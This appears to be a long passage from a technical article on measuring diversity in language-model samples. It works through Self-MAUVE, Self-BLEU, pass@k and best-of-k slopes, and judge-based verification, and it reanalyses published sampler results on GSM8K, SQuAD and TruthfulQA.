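The score separates the extremes well but ranks some of the cases between them strangely. A set with a single odd answer looks more diverse than a set divided evenly between two answers. The odd answer has to go in one half or the other, so the halves never match. When four samples give one answer and four give the other, the halves match in 18 of the 35 possible splits.

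The score also depends on which eight samples the model happens to produce. If two answers are equally likely, the halves match 27% of the time, which gives a score of 1. Over all possible draws, the score averages 0.77, with a standard deviation of 0.30. A model that gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% averages 0.82. Telling these two models apart would take more than 200 prompts of the same kind, even though the second model repeats itself much more often.

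The standard software also reports a smoothed version of MAUVE, which adds half a text to each collection's count in every cluster to prevent empty clusters from having an extreme effect. For eight different answers in eight clusters, smoothing raises the score from 0.004 to 0.56. A paper that reports Self-MAUVE on small sets therefore needs to state which version it used.

### One prompt at a time or all prompts together

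Liu and colleagues do not give the number of clusters, the embedding model or the scaling constant they used to compute their Self-MAUVE scores. They also do not say whether they scored each prompt separately and averaged the results, or pooled the answers to all prompts. Their scores for the four data sets all fall between 0.966 and 0.990.

Separate scoring with standard settings would not produce such high scores. If eight samples fall into two or more clusters, their average score over all splits is at most 0.82, the table's value for clusters of five and three. Having more than two clusters cannot raise this maximum, because merging clusters never lowers the score.

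On the SQuAD completion task, Self-MAUVE was at least 0.981 for every sampler. If this were an average over prompts with eight samples each, about nine in ten prompts would need all their samples in one cluster. With k-means set to at least two clusters, this happens only if the samples are identical. Identical samples have a Self-BLEU of 1, so the average Self-BLEU would be about 0.9 or higher, but Liu and colleagues report at most 0.60 for 2-grams. They must have pooled the prompts or used unusual settings, such as a much smaller scaling constant.

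Pooling samples across problems makes each half large enough for Self-MAUVE. GSM8K's standard test set has 1,319 problems, so if each problem contributes four samples to each half, each half contains 5,276 samples. By default, the software uses one cluster for every ten texts in a half, or about 528 clusters here. The expected score for two independent samples of this size from the same source is 0.966.

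However, each half contains four samples for every problem, and samples for the same problem are related, so the score retains some within-prompt signal. Differences between problems cancel out because every problem contributes equally to both halves. If each problem's eight samples all fall in one cluster, the halves match exactly and the score is 1, even if the problems occupy hundreds of different clusters.

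When the samples for a problem spread over several clusters, the halves begin to differ. Let d be the chance that two samples for the same problem fall in different clusters. If the clusters are about equally large, the expected JS divergence is approximately d × K/(4m). With one cluster per ten texts and c = 5, this gives the following scores:

| Chance that two samples for a problem fall in different clusters | Expected pooled Self-MAUVE |
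|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 |
| 25% | 0.998 |
| 50% | 0.991 |
| 75% | 0.980 |
| 100% | 0.966 |

Scores differ by only 0.034 points between complete repetition and complete scatter, and all the published scores lie within that range. This agreement does not prove that Liu and colleagues used these settings, since other combinations of cluster count and scaling constant could give similar values.

The table also shows that the pooled score is least sensitive where a loss of diversity would matter most. A model whose samples scatter 25% of the time scores only 0.002 below one whose samples never scatter. The difference in score between models whose samples scatter 75% and 100% of the time is about six times as large.

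Random variation is large compared with this range. If the samples were fully scattered, the GSM8K score with these settings would have a standard deviation of about 0.004 across sets of samples, and the difference between two samplers would have a standard deviation of about 0.005. The largest gap between samplers on any data set was 0.008, on GSM8K, so chance could explain it.

The signal also depends on splitting each prompt's samples before pooling them. If the software instead pools all the samples first and then splits them at random, the prompts no longer contribute equally to both halves. The expected score is then about 0.966 for any model that fills the clusters, including one that always gives the same answer to a given problem.

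### How many samples and clusters

MAUVE's developers recommend far more texts than most diversity tests draw per prompt. Pillutla and colleagues advise at least 1,000 on each side, compared with four when eight samples are split in half, and used 5,000 in their own experiments. The guide to the MAUVE software package recommends at least a few thousand. With 1,000 on each side, a single prompt would need 2,000 samples, and the GSM8K test set would need about 2.6 million.

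The default number of clusters also makes little sense for such small halves. According to the *Detailed API*, the package's list of settings, the default is a tenth of the number of texts, which for four texts is less than half a cluster. The software or the researcher therefore has to set the number another way. With eight samples, whether different answers count as different can depend on whether the number is set to two or eight.

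Pillutla and colleagues identify two sources of error. Sampling error grows with the ratio of clusters to samples, while the error from grouping different texts together falls as the number of clusters rises. Their theory suggests balancing the two by letting the number of clusters grow with the cube root of the number of samples. Under the package's default, the number of clusters grows in direct proportion to the number of samples, so there are about ten texts per cluster from each half, however large the collection.

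For two independent halves, that ratio of clusters to samples keeps the expected score near 0.966 however many samples there are. With a fixed number of clusters, increasing the samples per half from 1,000 to 100,000 would remove nearly all of the difference between the expected score and 1. Readers therefore need to know both the number of samples and the number of clusters to interpret the score.

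Adding samples can also raise Self-MAUVE, although it usually lowers MAUVE. Pillutla and colleagues warn that MAUVE tends to be too high when there are few samples and to fall as more are added. Ordinary MAUVE compares two different sources, and a small sample with few clusters can hide real differences between them. Self-MAUVE compares two halves of samples from the same source, so the halves differ only by chance. At a fixed number of clusters, extra samples reduce these chance differences and raise the score.

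A high score from a small sample means little, as a demonstration in the package guide shows. The demonstration compares 100 human-written texts from an Amazon data set with 100 machine-written ones and gets 0.9917. This is higher than every Self-MAUVE score that Liu and colleagues report, even though they compared texts from the same model.

Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, tested how these choices affect ordinary MAUVE. They fixed the diffusion language model and the data set and varied only the number of samples and the number of clusters. The score changed with both. With the standard ratio of one cluster per ten texts, the score was still changing at 5,000 samples.

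MAUVE's developers, Pillutla and colleagues, advise comparing scores with each other and not interpreting a single value. According to their guide, all settings must be exactly the same for every score compared. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation over several runs, and drawing more samples or using more random seeds when the differences are small. The package uses the same random seed for clustering by default, so rerunning it on the same two halves does not show how much the clustering affects the score.

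If all the scores in a comparison are very close to 1, the guide suggests raising the scaling constant c. Two models that score 0.991 and 0.980 with c = 5 would score about 0.966 and 0.934 with c = 10 on the same histograms, which makes the gap easier to see. But raising c also spreads out the random variation, so it does not make a real difference easier to distinguish from chance.

### What the embedding can miss

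Self-MAUVE can detect variety only if the embedding places different answers in different clusters. Pillutla and colleagues found that embeddings from most language models produced useful MAUVE scores, as did those from GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. Methods that match strings of characters did not show the expected trends. These tests compared human and machine text, so they do not show that the embeddings can distinguish different solutions to one maths problem.

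The standard embedding also reacts very little to changes early in a text. Kornhardt and colleagues replaced words at the beginning with random ones, and MAUVE did not detect the damage. This reproduced a 2023 result by He and colleagues, which also covered changes in the middle of a text. The embedding comes from GPT-2's last token, which the whole text can influence, but in practice the last part has much more influence.

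If the embedding mostly reflects the last sentence of a maths solution, it could hide differences that matter. Two solutions that use different methods but both end with "The teacher has 180 pens." would probably fall in the same cluster. A solution that uses one of these methods but ends with "The answer is 180" might fall in another cluster, although it adds no new method.

Averaging all the token embeddings makes MAUVE respond to changes at the beginning of a text, but it can make the score too sensitive in other ways. Kornhardt and colleagues inserted a special token at random into the texts. With averaged embeddings, MAUVE was close to zero by an insertion rate of 10%, and it could not distinguish moderate from severe damage. Their alternative, SOL, compares the full sets of token embeddings without clustering them. It detected changes at the beginning and matched human rankings better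 than MAUVE did, but they tested it on differences between data sets and models, not on split halves.

Including the prompt in each text can further reduce the within-prompt signal. The package guide describes each input as a complete text with its context, which suits a comparison between human and machine continuations of the same passage. But when researchers pool samples from many prompts, those that share a prompt may all fall into one cluster because of the shared text, which pushes the pooled score towards 1 even if the answers differ.

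Short answers are another problem. Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE can separate collections of long texts but may miss differences between short ones. They recommend at least 256 tokens per text, preferably 512. Liu and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens on the SQuAD tasks and TruthfulQA, and to 256 on GSM8K.

### When Self-MAUVE is still usable

Self-MAUVE can rank two samplers if the researcher uses the same prompts, number of samples, size of halves, embedding, number of clusters and scaling constant for both. It also helps to pool the embedded outputs of both samplers and fit one set of clusters to them. Separate sets of clusters may split a repetitive sampler's outputs by tiny differences that would fall within a single cluster for the other sampler.

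Averaging over many splits easily removes the noise that comes from using a single random split. Eight samples per prompt can be split into two halves of four in 35 ways, and averaging the scores of all 35 requires generating no new text. When prompts are pooled, there are too many combinations to score them all, but averaging over a few hundred random splits, with each prompt's samples divided four and four, gives a stable result.

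The spread across the repeated splits does not measure all the uncertainty, because every split uses the same samples. A bootstrap over prompts, like the one for pass@k slopes, covers more of it. Here the researcher bootstraps the difference between the two samplers' average scores.

To interpret a score, the researcher also needs the scores that complete repetition and complete scatter would give with the same settings. Complete repetition gives 1. To estimate the score for complete scatter, the researcher can keep the pooled samples and clusters but shuffle the prompt labels before splitting, so that each group of eight contains samples for unrelated prompts. If the shuffled score is 0.966 and the real score is 0.967, the samples for a prompt are spread over the clusters almost as widely as samples for different prompts. If the real score were 0.999 instead, nearly all of each prompt's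 samples would fall in one cluster.

Repeated splits can also help check whether a faster sampler has changed the outputs. A researcher can compute ordinary MAUVE between four samples per prompt from the old sampler and four from the new one, then compare that score with repeated split-half scores for the old sampler. A score well below the split-half range shows that the two samplers produce different text. It does not show which is more diverse, since the new sampler may have lost some answers, gained some or started making more mistakes.

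Once the samples are clustered, researchers can measure diversity more directly than with Self-MAUVE by taking every pair of samples for the same prompt and computing the fraction that fall in different clusters. With seven copies of one answer and one of another, this is 7 of the 28 pairs, or 25%. With four copies of each, it is 16 pairs, or 57%, so the even division correctly counts as more diverse. This fraction still depends on the embedding and the number of clusters, but it needs no random split, and its expected value does not change with the number of samples if the clusters stay fixed.

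## Using the measures on tasks without unit tests

Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE use only the sampled texts, but the pass@k slope also requires each sample to be marked correct or incorrect. Outside programming, the check is usually weaker than a set of unit tests. For a maths problem, it can compare final answers. A short factual question has a reference answer, but a correct reply may word it differently, and a conversation has no right answer to compare with.

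### Matching the final answer in maths

For a maths problem with one final answer, pass@k works as it does for code if the software can find the answer in each sample. Liu and colleagues scored GSM8K with a filter called flexible-extract, which takes the last number in the text. The filter accepts answers in almost any format, but it marks a correct sample wrong if another number follows the answer. For example, it would extract 12 instead of 180 from "The teacher has 180 pens, in boxes of 12".

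Errors like this can produce a slope even when the answers have no diversity. Suppose a model always solves a problem, but one sample in ten ends with the wrong number. The filter passes 90% of the samples, and the slope from k = 1 to k = 8 is 3.1 points per doubling, the same as for a model that really gets one answer in ten wrong.

Answer matching can also make the opposite error and accept a correct answer that rests on bad reasoning. Wen and colleagues give an example from the AIME 2024 competition, in which the four corners of a rhombus ABCD lie on a hyperbola and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is below BD² for every such rhombus, and the answer is 480. Qwen2.5-32B's solution wrongly treats the rhombus as a square. The only square that fits has a BD² of 960, but the solution also puts a corner at the wrong distance from the centre, which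 halves the result to 480, so answer matching marks it as correct.

Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@K to exclude such solutions. It uses the usual pass@k estimator but counts a sample only if its answer is correct and a judge model approves its reasoning. If each of the judge's three checks independently approved 10% of flawed solutions, requiring all three to approve would cut that to 0.1%. Repeated checks do not help if the judge misses the same flaw every time.

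Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges notice damaged reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions that two Qwen3.5 models had written for maths problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese. A program then made four damaged copies of each solution. The judges were DeepSeek's V4-Flash, Qwen3.6 and the smaller model that Wen and colleagues had used, and a majority of three checks decided each verdict. The table shows the share of solutions that each judge approved:

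| Version of the solution | V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | Judge used by Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | about 85% | about 92% | about 87% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Correct answer replaced by the same wrong number throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

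None of the judges reacted measurably to a changed number in the middle of a solution. V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 rejected most solutions in which only the final answer was wrong. They approved more solutions when the wrong number ran throughout, even though this damages more of the reasoning. Catching wrong answers is of little use here, because CoT-Pass@K applies the judge only to samples with correct answers.

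Some of the edits did only mild damage, and some may have been harmless slips, because Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on each changed number. Judges also reject some real solutions. Qwen3.6 approved only 61.6% of the correctly answered samples from older Qwen2.5 models, compared with 94.8% from newer Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. Qwen3.6 therefore responds to some difference between the two groups, but the audit gives little reason to assume that the difference is in how sound the reasoning is.

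Adding the judge hardly changes the slope for the newer models. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K grew from 2.0 points at k = 1 to 4.1 at k = 64, which lowers the average rise per doubling of k by about 0.35 points. For the Qwen2.5 models, the gap grew from 2.7 to 19.7 points, which lowers the average rise by about 2.8 points. A problem counts at k = 64 if the judge approves at least one solution, and the newer models typically had dozens of correct samples for each problem they solved. These models had at most nine billion parameters, so the result may differ for larger ones.

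A judge can also run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. When Gemma 4 judged the Qwen3.5 models' solutions to competition problems, this happened in 33% to 54% of its checks. Unfinished checks cannot count as approvals. For solutions written with extended reasoning, counting them as approvals would have removed 92.7% of a 5.7-point gap between pass@64 and CoT-Pass@64. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend publishing a judge's approval rates on deliberately damaged solutions, and reporting ordinary pass@k next to the judged version at more than one token limit.

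### Grading short answers by the best score

SQuADv2 asks questions about a passage, and its F1 score gives partial credit for words shared with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the reply's words that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the reply. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The standard scoring ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "the Rhine", the reply "Rhine" scores 1. "It flows into the Rhine" is just as correct, but only one of its four counted words is in the reference. Its precision is 0.25 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.4.

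Liu and colleagues replaced pass@k on this task with the best F1 among k samples, averaged over the questions. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) calls this kind of measure max@k, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* calls it best-of-k. When scores are all 0 or 1, the measure is identical to pass@k.

It also has an unbiased estimator for cases where n is larger than k. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, so that g₁ is the lowest and gₙ the highest. The score gᵢ is the best in a set of k samples if the other k − 1 all come from the i − 1 samples below it, which can happen in C(i−1, k−1) ways. The estimate is therefore

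Σ C(i−1, k−1) gᵢ / C(n, k), for i from k to n

Suppose four samples score 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. The best score is 0.4 in one of the six possible pairs, 0.5 in two and 1 in three. The estimate for k = 2 is (0.4 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1) / 6 = 0.73, compared with an average of 0.475 for a single sample.

The slope of this measure depends on how widely the scores spread. For normally distributed scores, the expected best of k lies above the average by a fixed number of standard deviations that depends only on k, a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses in its analysis of choosing the best of several samples. The distances are:

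| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations above the average | 0 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 |

Fitting a line to these four values gives a slope of 0.47 standard deviations per doubling. Liu and colleagues report slopes between 4.7 and 5.9 points for SQuADv2, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 10 to 13 points among replies to the same question. The conversion is rough because F1 is bounded between 0 and 1 and many replies score exactly 0 or 1.

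As long as scores stay well away from those limits, raising every score by the same amount raises the whole curve and leaves its slope unchanged. A better model therefore does not look less diverse just because its first answers improved, as it can with the pass@k slope.

But the slope measures spread in scores, which can differ from variety in answers. Two replies with different content add nothing to the slope if they have the same F1. A model that gives the right answer every time can still have a steep slope if its wording varies. If it replies "Rhine" half the time and "It flows into the Rhine" otherwise, the expected best F1 rises from 70 points at k = 1 to 99.8 at k = 8. The fitted slope is about 10 points per doubling, far above any of the SQuADv2 slopes.

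Random scoring errors raise the slope too. If sample quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and independent scoring errors also have a standard deviation of 10, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or 14.1, and the slope is 6.7 points per doubling instead of 4.7. But the true quality of the top-scoring sample rises by 3.3 points per doubling, because some samples score highest due to a lucky error. F1 gives the same text the same score every time, so this problem mostly affects judge models.

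### TruthfulQA

Liu and colleagues do not report pass@k or a slope for TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They give Self-BLEU, Self-MAUVE and several accuracy scores, one of which appears in the last column:

| Sampler | Self-BLEU, 1-grams | Self-BLEU, 2-grams | Self-MAUVE | BLEU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-step | 0.898 | 0.862 | 0.983 | 53.9% |
| Confidence threshold | 0.903 | 0.867 | 0.984 | 55.3% |
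| Old indicator | 0.903 | 0.867 | 0.980 | 57.9% |
| New indicator | 0.901 | 0.864 | 0.985 | 61.6% |

BLEU accuracy counts a reply as right if it matches the closest answer in a list of true reference answers better than the closest in a list of false ones. This mark could serve as a verifier, but a reply can share most of its words with a true answer and still contradict it, and such errors would affect the slope. If the marks varied like coin tosses from sample to sample, the slope would be 16.8 points per doubling whether or not the answers differed. It was therefore reasonable to leave the slope out.

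The Self-BLEU scores show that replies to the same question share most of their words, with little difference between the four samplers, but the replies may still disagree. Adding "not" to a ten-word sentence can reverse its meaning, yet the 1-gram Self-BLEU of the two versions is about 0.90, the same as the scores in the table. If a model restates the question in its reply, most of the overlap may come from the question.

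Self-MAUVE adds little here. The scores differ by at most 0.005, about the difference expected by chance between two samplers on GSM8K. The replies were also shorter than MAUVE's developers advise.

Similar diversity scores also do not mean that the samplers produce similar replies. On TruthfulQA's 817 questions, BLEU accuracy was 7.7 points higher for the new indicator than for full-step sampling, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. Self-BLEU changed by no more than 0.003. The replies may differ in truthfulness or only in wording.

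### Using a judge model as the verifier

Dialogue and creative writing have no reference answer to match, so researchers can instead have a judge model score every sample and count those above a threshold as passes. They can then calculate pass@k as usual, but the slope depends on the threshold.

Suppose a judge scores replies out of 10. For two imaginary models, the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 on every prompt, but one model averages 5 and the other averages 6. The table gives their pass@k slopes from k = 1 to k = 8, in percentage points per doubling:

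| Passing score | Model averaging 5 | Model averaging 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 16.8 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 19.8 | 16.8 |
| 7 | 4.8 | 19.8 |

The weaker model looks more diverse with a passing score of 6, but the stronger one looks far more diverse with a passing score of 7. Their scores are equally spread out, and the slope of the best score among k samples is 0.47 for both. This best-of-k slope is therefore a better choice than a threshold when a judge gives graded scores. Someone who needs a threshold can report the pass@k slope at several thresholds.

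Randomness in the judge can look like diversity. If a judge passes a borderline reply half the time, eight identical copies have a 99.6% chance of at least one pass. Scoring each distinct text once and reusing the score for its copies removes this effect for exact repeats. Near-copies still receive separate scores, so averaging several judgments of each text also helps.

Systematic errors are harder to remove, and they matter more as k grows. With 64 samples, the top-scoring one lies in the highest 1% of the model's score distribution nearly half the time. A judge can be accurate on most replies and still misjudge the ones in that top 1%. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens to true quality when a user always takes the sample with the highest score. It assumes that true quality has an upper limit and that each score is true quality plus an independent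 error.

If the errors are normally distributed, quality keeps improving as the number of samples grows. If large errors are more common, as in a Laplace distribution, quality levels off. If very large errors are common enough, as in Student's t-distribution, a very high score mostly indicates a large error, and the expected quality of the chosen sample falls back to the average.

Gui and colleagues also tested reward models, which are trained to score answers, on maths problems with known answers. They drew 256 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and measured how often the answer each reward model chose was correct. Given both the question and the answer, none of the four reward models showed a clear decline in the share of correct choices as the number of samples grew. When one of them, Tulu, scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, this share peaked at four samples and was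 6.0 points lower at 256. In public data with 32 answers per prompt, declines were rare and occurred only in code generation.

This suggests that moderate values of k are usually safe, although the evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers and may not apply to stories or conversation. A decline would not show in the best-of-k curve, because adding samples can never lower the highest score.

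Reporting quality and diversity separately is often clearer. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* does this for instruction following, dialogue and creative writing, pairing each of 11 diversity measures with each of two quality measures. In a preliminary test, ten samples from the base version of Llama-3-8B fell into an average of 8.13 groups with different meanings, compared with 2.58 for the version trained to follow instructions. But the average score from a reward model was 1.28 for the base version and 7.62 for the trained one. A single pass@k slope would combine these two large differences into one number that depends on the threshold.

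### Self-BLEU in dialogue

Self-BLEU does not require a judge, but a prompt that fixes much of the content also fixes some of the wording. If the model follows the prompt, the score therefore cannot fall below a certain minimum. This minimum differs between prompts, so a high score may be due more to the task than to the model.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026) used Self-BLEU on 100 excerpts from recorded interviews. The models were given five turns of conversation and a one-line summary of what the real speaker said next, and they wrote the sixth turn. According to one summary, the speaker did not know how the family got its first home but recalled living in Bladensburg.

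Each model wrote 50 continuations per excerpt at temperature 1.0. The team computed pooled Self-BLEU for each excerpt and averaged the scores over all 100:

| Model | Mean Self-BLEU | Standard deviation between excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 0.71 | 0.15 |

De Timmerman and colleagues caution that some overlap is unavoidable because all 50 continuations follow the same summary. In the example, nearly every faithful continuation has to mention Bladensburg and a home. With 49 references, most common words and many common phrases will also appear in at least one of them. The team argues that comparing the models is still informative because all three had the same summaries.

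That argument supports the order of the scores better than their size. If the floor were 0.6, GPT-4.1 mini would be 0.24 above it and Gemini without reasoning 0.11, so the first would have more than twice as much avoidable overlap. If the floor were 0.3, the figures would be 0.54 and 0.41, so the first would have only about a third more. The study's data aren't enough to estimate the floor, because each excerpt has only one real sixth turn. To estimate it, researchers could ask several people to write the turn from the same summary, then score the models' continuations against the same number of references.

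Length also complicates the comparison. GPT-4.1 mini's turns averaged 24 words, compared with 16 and 18 for the two Gemini settings, which may have raised its score. The gap of 0.02 between GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini with reasoning is only slightly larger than its standard error of about 0.016, if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. The paper concludes that Gemini with reasoning is the least diverse of the three, but GPT-4.1 mini has the higher Self-BLEU, and the scores don't firmly rank the two. The 0.11 gap between Gemini with and without reasoning is much better supported, since it is several times its standard error and the turns were of similar length.

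GPT-4.1 mini had the most overlap, but it did best when a linguist compared pairs of continuations without knowing which model had written them. Counting a tie as half a win, it won 76% of its comparisons against Gemini without reasoning and 72% against Gemini with reasoning. Only one person judged the pairs. The longer continuation also won 72% of the comparisons that weren't ties, so length may explain part of the preference.

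Self-BLEU also cannot show which ways of speaking are missing, because a model could vary its wording widely and still never use, for example, the grammatical features of African American English. An automatic classifier found at least one of five such features in 14% of the real sixth turns, but in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' continuations.

### What each measure needs from a task

| Measure | What the task has to provide | Main risk without unit tests |
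|---|---|---|
| Pass@k slope | A right-or-wrong check that seldom passes a bad sample or fails a good one | Lucky answers, matching errors or the choice of threshold change the slope |
| Best-of-k slope | A graded score that is stable for the same text and has room to rise | Differences in wording and scoring errors count as diversity |
| Self-BLEU | Several samples per prompt, of similar length, with wording that the prompt leaves open | The prompt forces samples to overlap |
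| Self-MAUVE | Thousands of fairly long texts, with the same prompts in both halves | Short texts or small samples hide real differences |

Pooling the 50 continuations of all 100 interview excerpts would put 2,500 texts in each half, which is enough by the standards of Self-MAUVE's developers. But the continuations are only 16 to 24 words long, far shorter than the 256 tokens the developers recommend.

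## When the three measures disagree

Liu and colleagues report all three measures for three data sets, and in each data set the most diverse sampler depends on the measure used. Many of the differences in score are small enough to be due to chance. But the measures can disagree even with unlimited data, because samples can vary in whether they pass without varying much in wording, or the reverse.

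### Results on GSM8K and the SQuAD tasks

The table gives each sampler's score with one and eight samples, followed by the three measures. For SQuADv2, the scores are average best F1 instead of pass@k.

| Data set | Sampler | k = 1 | k = 8 | Slope | Self-BLEU, 1-grams | Self-BLEU, 2-grams | Self-MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Full-step | 76.95 | 93.48 | 5.47 | 0.916 | 0.883 | 0.966 |
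| GSM8K | Confidence threshold | 77.55 | 93.85 | 5.44 | 0.920 | 0.887 | 0.974 |
| GSM8K | Old indicator | 77.78 | 93.70 | 5.28 | 0.919 | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| GSM8K | New indicator | 77.33 | 94.47 | 5.73 | 0.918 | 0.884 | 0.973 |
| SQuAD completion | Full-step | 78.3 | 91.3 | 4.39 | 0.809 | 0.600 | 0.981 |
| SQuAD completion | Confidence threshold | 77.5 | 89.5 | 3.90 | 0.802 | 0.600 | 0.986 |
| SQuAD completion | Old indicator | 76.8 | 89.7 | 4.23 | 0.810 | 0.592 | 0.982 |
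| SQuAD completion | New indicator | 76.8 | 89.8 | 4.31 | 0.811 | 0.589 | 0.981 |
| SQuADv2 | Full-step | 27.64 | 41.92 | 4.85 | 0.792 | 0.710 | 0.989 |
| SQuADv2 | Confidence threshold | 28.05 | 42.21 | 4.72 | 0.792 | 0.710 | 0.989 |
| SQuADv2 | Old indicator | 27.85 | 43.20 | 5.09 | 0.797 | 0.723 | 0.989 |
| SQuADv2 | New indicator | 27.09 | 45.20 | 5.94 | 0.802 | 0.720 | 0.990 |

On SQuADv2, the new indicator has the steepest pass@k slope (5.94, against 4.85 for full-step sampling), but it looks slightly less diverse than full-step sampling by Self-BLEU and Self-MAUVE. The measures also conflict on GSM8K, where the new indicator again has the steepest slope (5.73 against 5.47) but a worse Self-MAUVE (0.973 against 0.966).

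Even the two versions of Self-BLEU disagree. On SQuAD completion, the new indicator has the highest single-word overlap of the four samplers but the lowest 2-gram overlap.

### Which gaps could be chance

The tables have no error bars, but the GSM8K scores suggest how noisy the results are. All 16 pass@k scores, for four samplers at four values of k, are within 0.01 percentage points of a score that corresponds to solving a whole number of the 1,319 problems. Averages over many sets of k samples would rarely all be this close. The team therefore probably checked whether a single set of k answers to each problem included a correct one, which is noisier than averaging.

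We can roughly estimate that noise by assuming that the problems' success probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.615 and 0.184, which predicts a curve within about 0.1 points of the full-step scores. Two samplers with identical success probabilities would then have slopes within 0.8 points of each other in 95% of experiments. The largest gap on GSM8K, 0.45 points, is within that range. Averaging over all subsets of k samples from the eight would have cut the limit from 0.8 to about 0.4 points.

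The SQuAD completion scores are all consistent with a test of 600 questions. On a test of that size, chance could produce slope gaps of about 1 point, twice the largest gap in the table.

SQuADv2 may be different. With about 2,000 questions, a slope gap of 1.09 would be hard to explain by chance, even if scores varied as much as possible from sample to sample. Liu and colleagues don't state how many questions they used, but the standard evaluation set has nearly 12,000. If they used most of it, the gap is probably real.

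Small gaps in Self-BLEU can also arise by chance. If its standard deviation between questions is 0.15, the highest value in the dialogue study of African American English, chance gaps between two samplers would stay below about 0.004 with 12,000 questions but could reach about 0.01 with 1,319. The 1-gram gap of 0.010 on SQuADv2 could therefore be real, while the GSM8K gaps of 0.004 or less could easily be chance. This estimate probably overstates the noise because it treats the samplers as independent, even though they all answered the same questions.

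The Self-MAUVE gaps are weak evidence because the samplers differ by at most 0.001 on SQuADv2, and the larger gaps on GSM8K could be due to chance.

*BCT* (2026) shows how to test such gaps properly. It compares a new way of lowering the temperature in flow language models with another, also using eight samples for each GSM8K problem. It computes pass@k with the unbiased estimator and bootstraps the difference between the two methods by resampling problems. At every temperature below 1 and every k up to 8, the 95% interval for the new method's lead was above zero.

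### Weighing the claim of no loss

The data support a weaker claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that their method causes no additional loss of diversity. On GSM8K, the new indicator's slope is 0.26 higher than that of full-step sampling, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 0.5 to a gain of about 1.0. The slope is therefore unlikely to have fallen by more than a tenth, though it may have fallen by less.

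They also conclude that retraining the indicator on random runs increased diversity. The new indicator has a steeper slope than the old one on all four data sets with a slope, including HumanEval. If the two were equally diverse, this would happen about one time in 16. Most of the evidence comes from SQuADv2, where the gap is 0.85. Self-BLEU gives no clear support there, because the new indicator has more overlap than the old one in single words but less in 2-grams.

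Full-step sampling is also a weak baseline for diversity. It reveals the position where the model is most confident, and *A Tale of Two Temperatures* (2026) reports that this rule gives LLaDA-8B-Instruct a lower pass@k at larger k than left-to-right generation. A faster sampler can match full-step sampling and still have this lower pass@k.

GSM8K also gives a sampler few chances to lose solution methods. Lee and colleagues searched its 1,319 test problems for those with at least three distinct approaches that a mid-sized model could carry out, and only nine qualified. Their filter also removed problems with short solutions, so the true number may be higher. Still, similar scores on GSM8K are weak evidence that a sampler would preserve different methods on harder problems.

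### Four samplers answering one question

An invented example separates real disagreement from noise. Four samplers each answer the question about 15 boxes of 12 pens eight times:

- The paraphraser always multiplies 15 by 12 and gets 180, but words the solution differently each time.
- The guesser always writes "The teacher has N pens" and picks N at random from 120, 150, 180 and 210.
- The scrambler writes random words.
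- The method switcher always gets 180, but it may multiply, split the boxes into ten and five, add 12 fifteen times, or calculate 30 times 6.

The table assumes that one set of clusters, fitted to all the samplers' outputs together, is used for Self-MAUVE.

| Sampler | Pass@1 | Pass@k slope | Self-BLEU | Self-MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser | 100% | 0, because every sample passes | Low, because few phrases recur | 1 if the clusters follow meaning, near 0 if each wording has its own cluster |
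| Guesser | 25% | 22.0, because a new guess often succeeds where others failed | About 0.95, because only the number changes | 1 if the clusters ignore the number, lower if they separate the four answers |
| Scrambler | 0% | 0, because every sample fails | Near 0, because almost no phrases recur | Near 0 if each text has its own cluster, 1 if all the nonsense shares one |
| Method switcher | 100% | 0, because every sample passes | Low to moderate, because the methods share some wording | About 0.29 if each method has its own cluster and appears twice, 1 if all share one |

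The pass@k slope does not distinguish the paraphraser from the method switcher, because they are right equally often. The scrambler's slope is also zero, but its pass@1 distinguishes it from the other two.

Self-BLEU fails to distinguish the same two samplers, and it may even rank the paraphraser as more diverse if outputs that use different methods share more wording than the paraphrases do. It ranks the scrambler as the most diverse.

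Self-MAUVE is most likely to give the paraphraser and the guesser similar scores. An embedding that captures the subject but not the arithmetic can put all the samples from both in one cluster, even though the guesser gives four different answers.

The paraphraser is a realistic case. Lee and colleagues rewrote real solutions without changing the approach, for example by replacing y = mx + b with mx − y + b = 0. These small changes left solutions with the same approach further apart, in both 2-grams and embeddings, than original solutions with different approaches.

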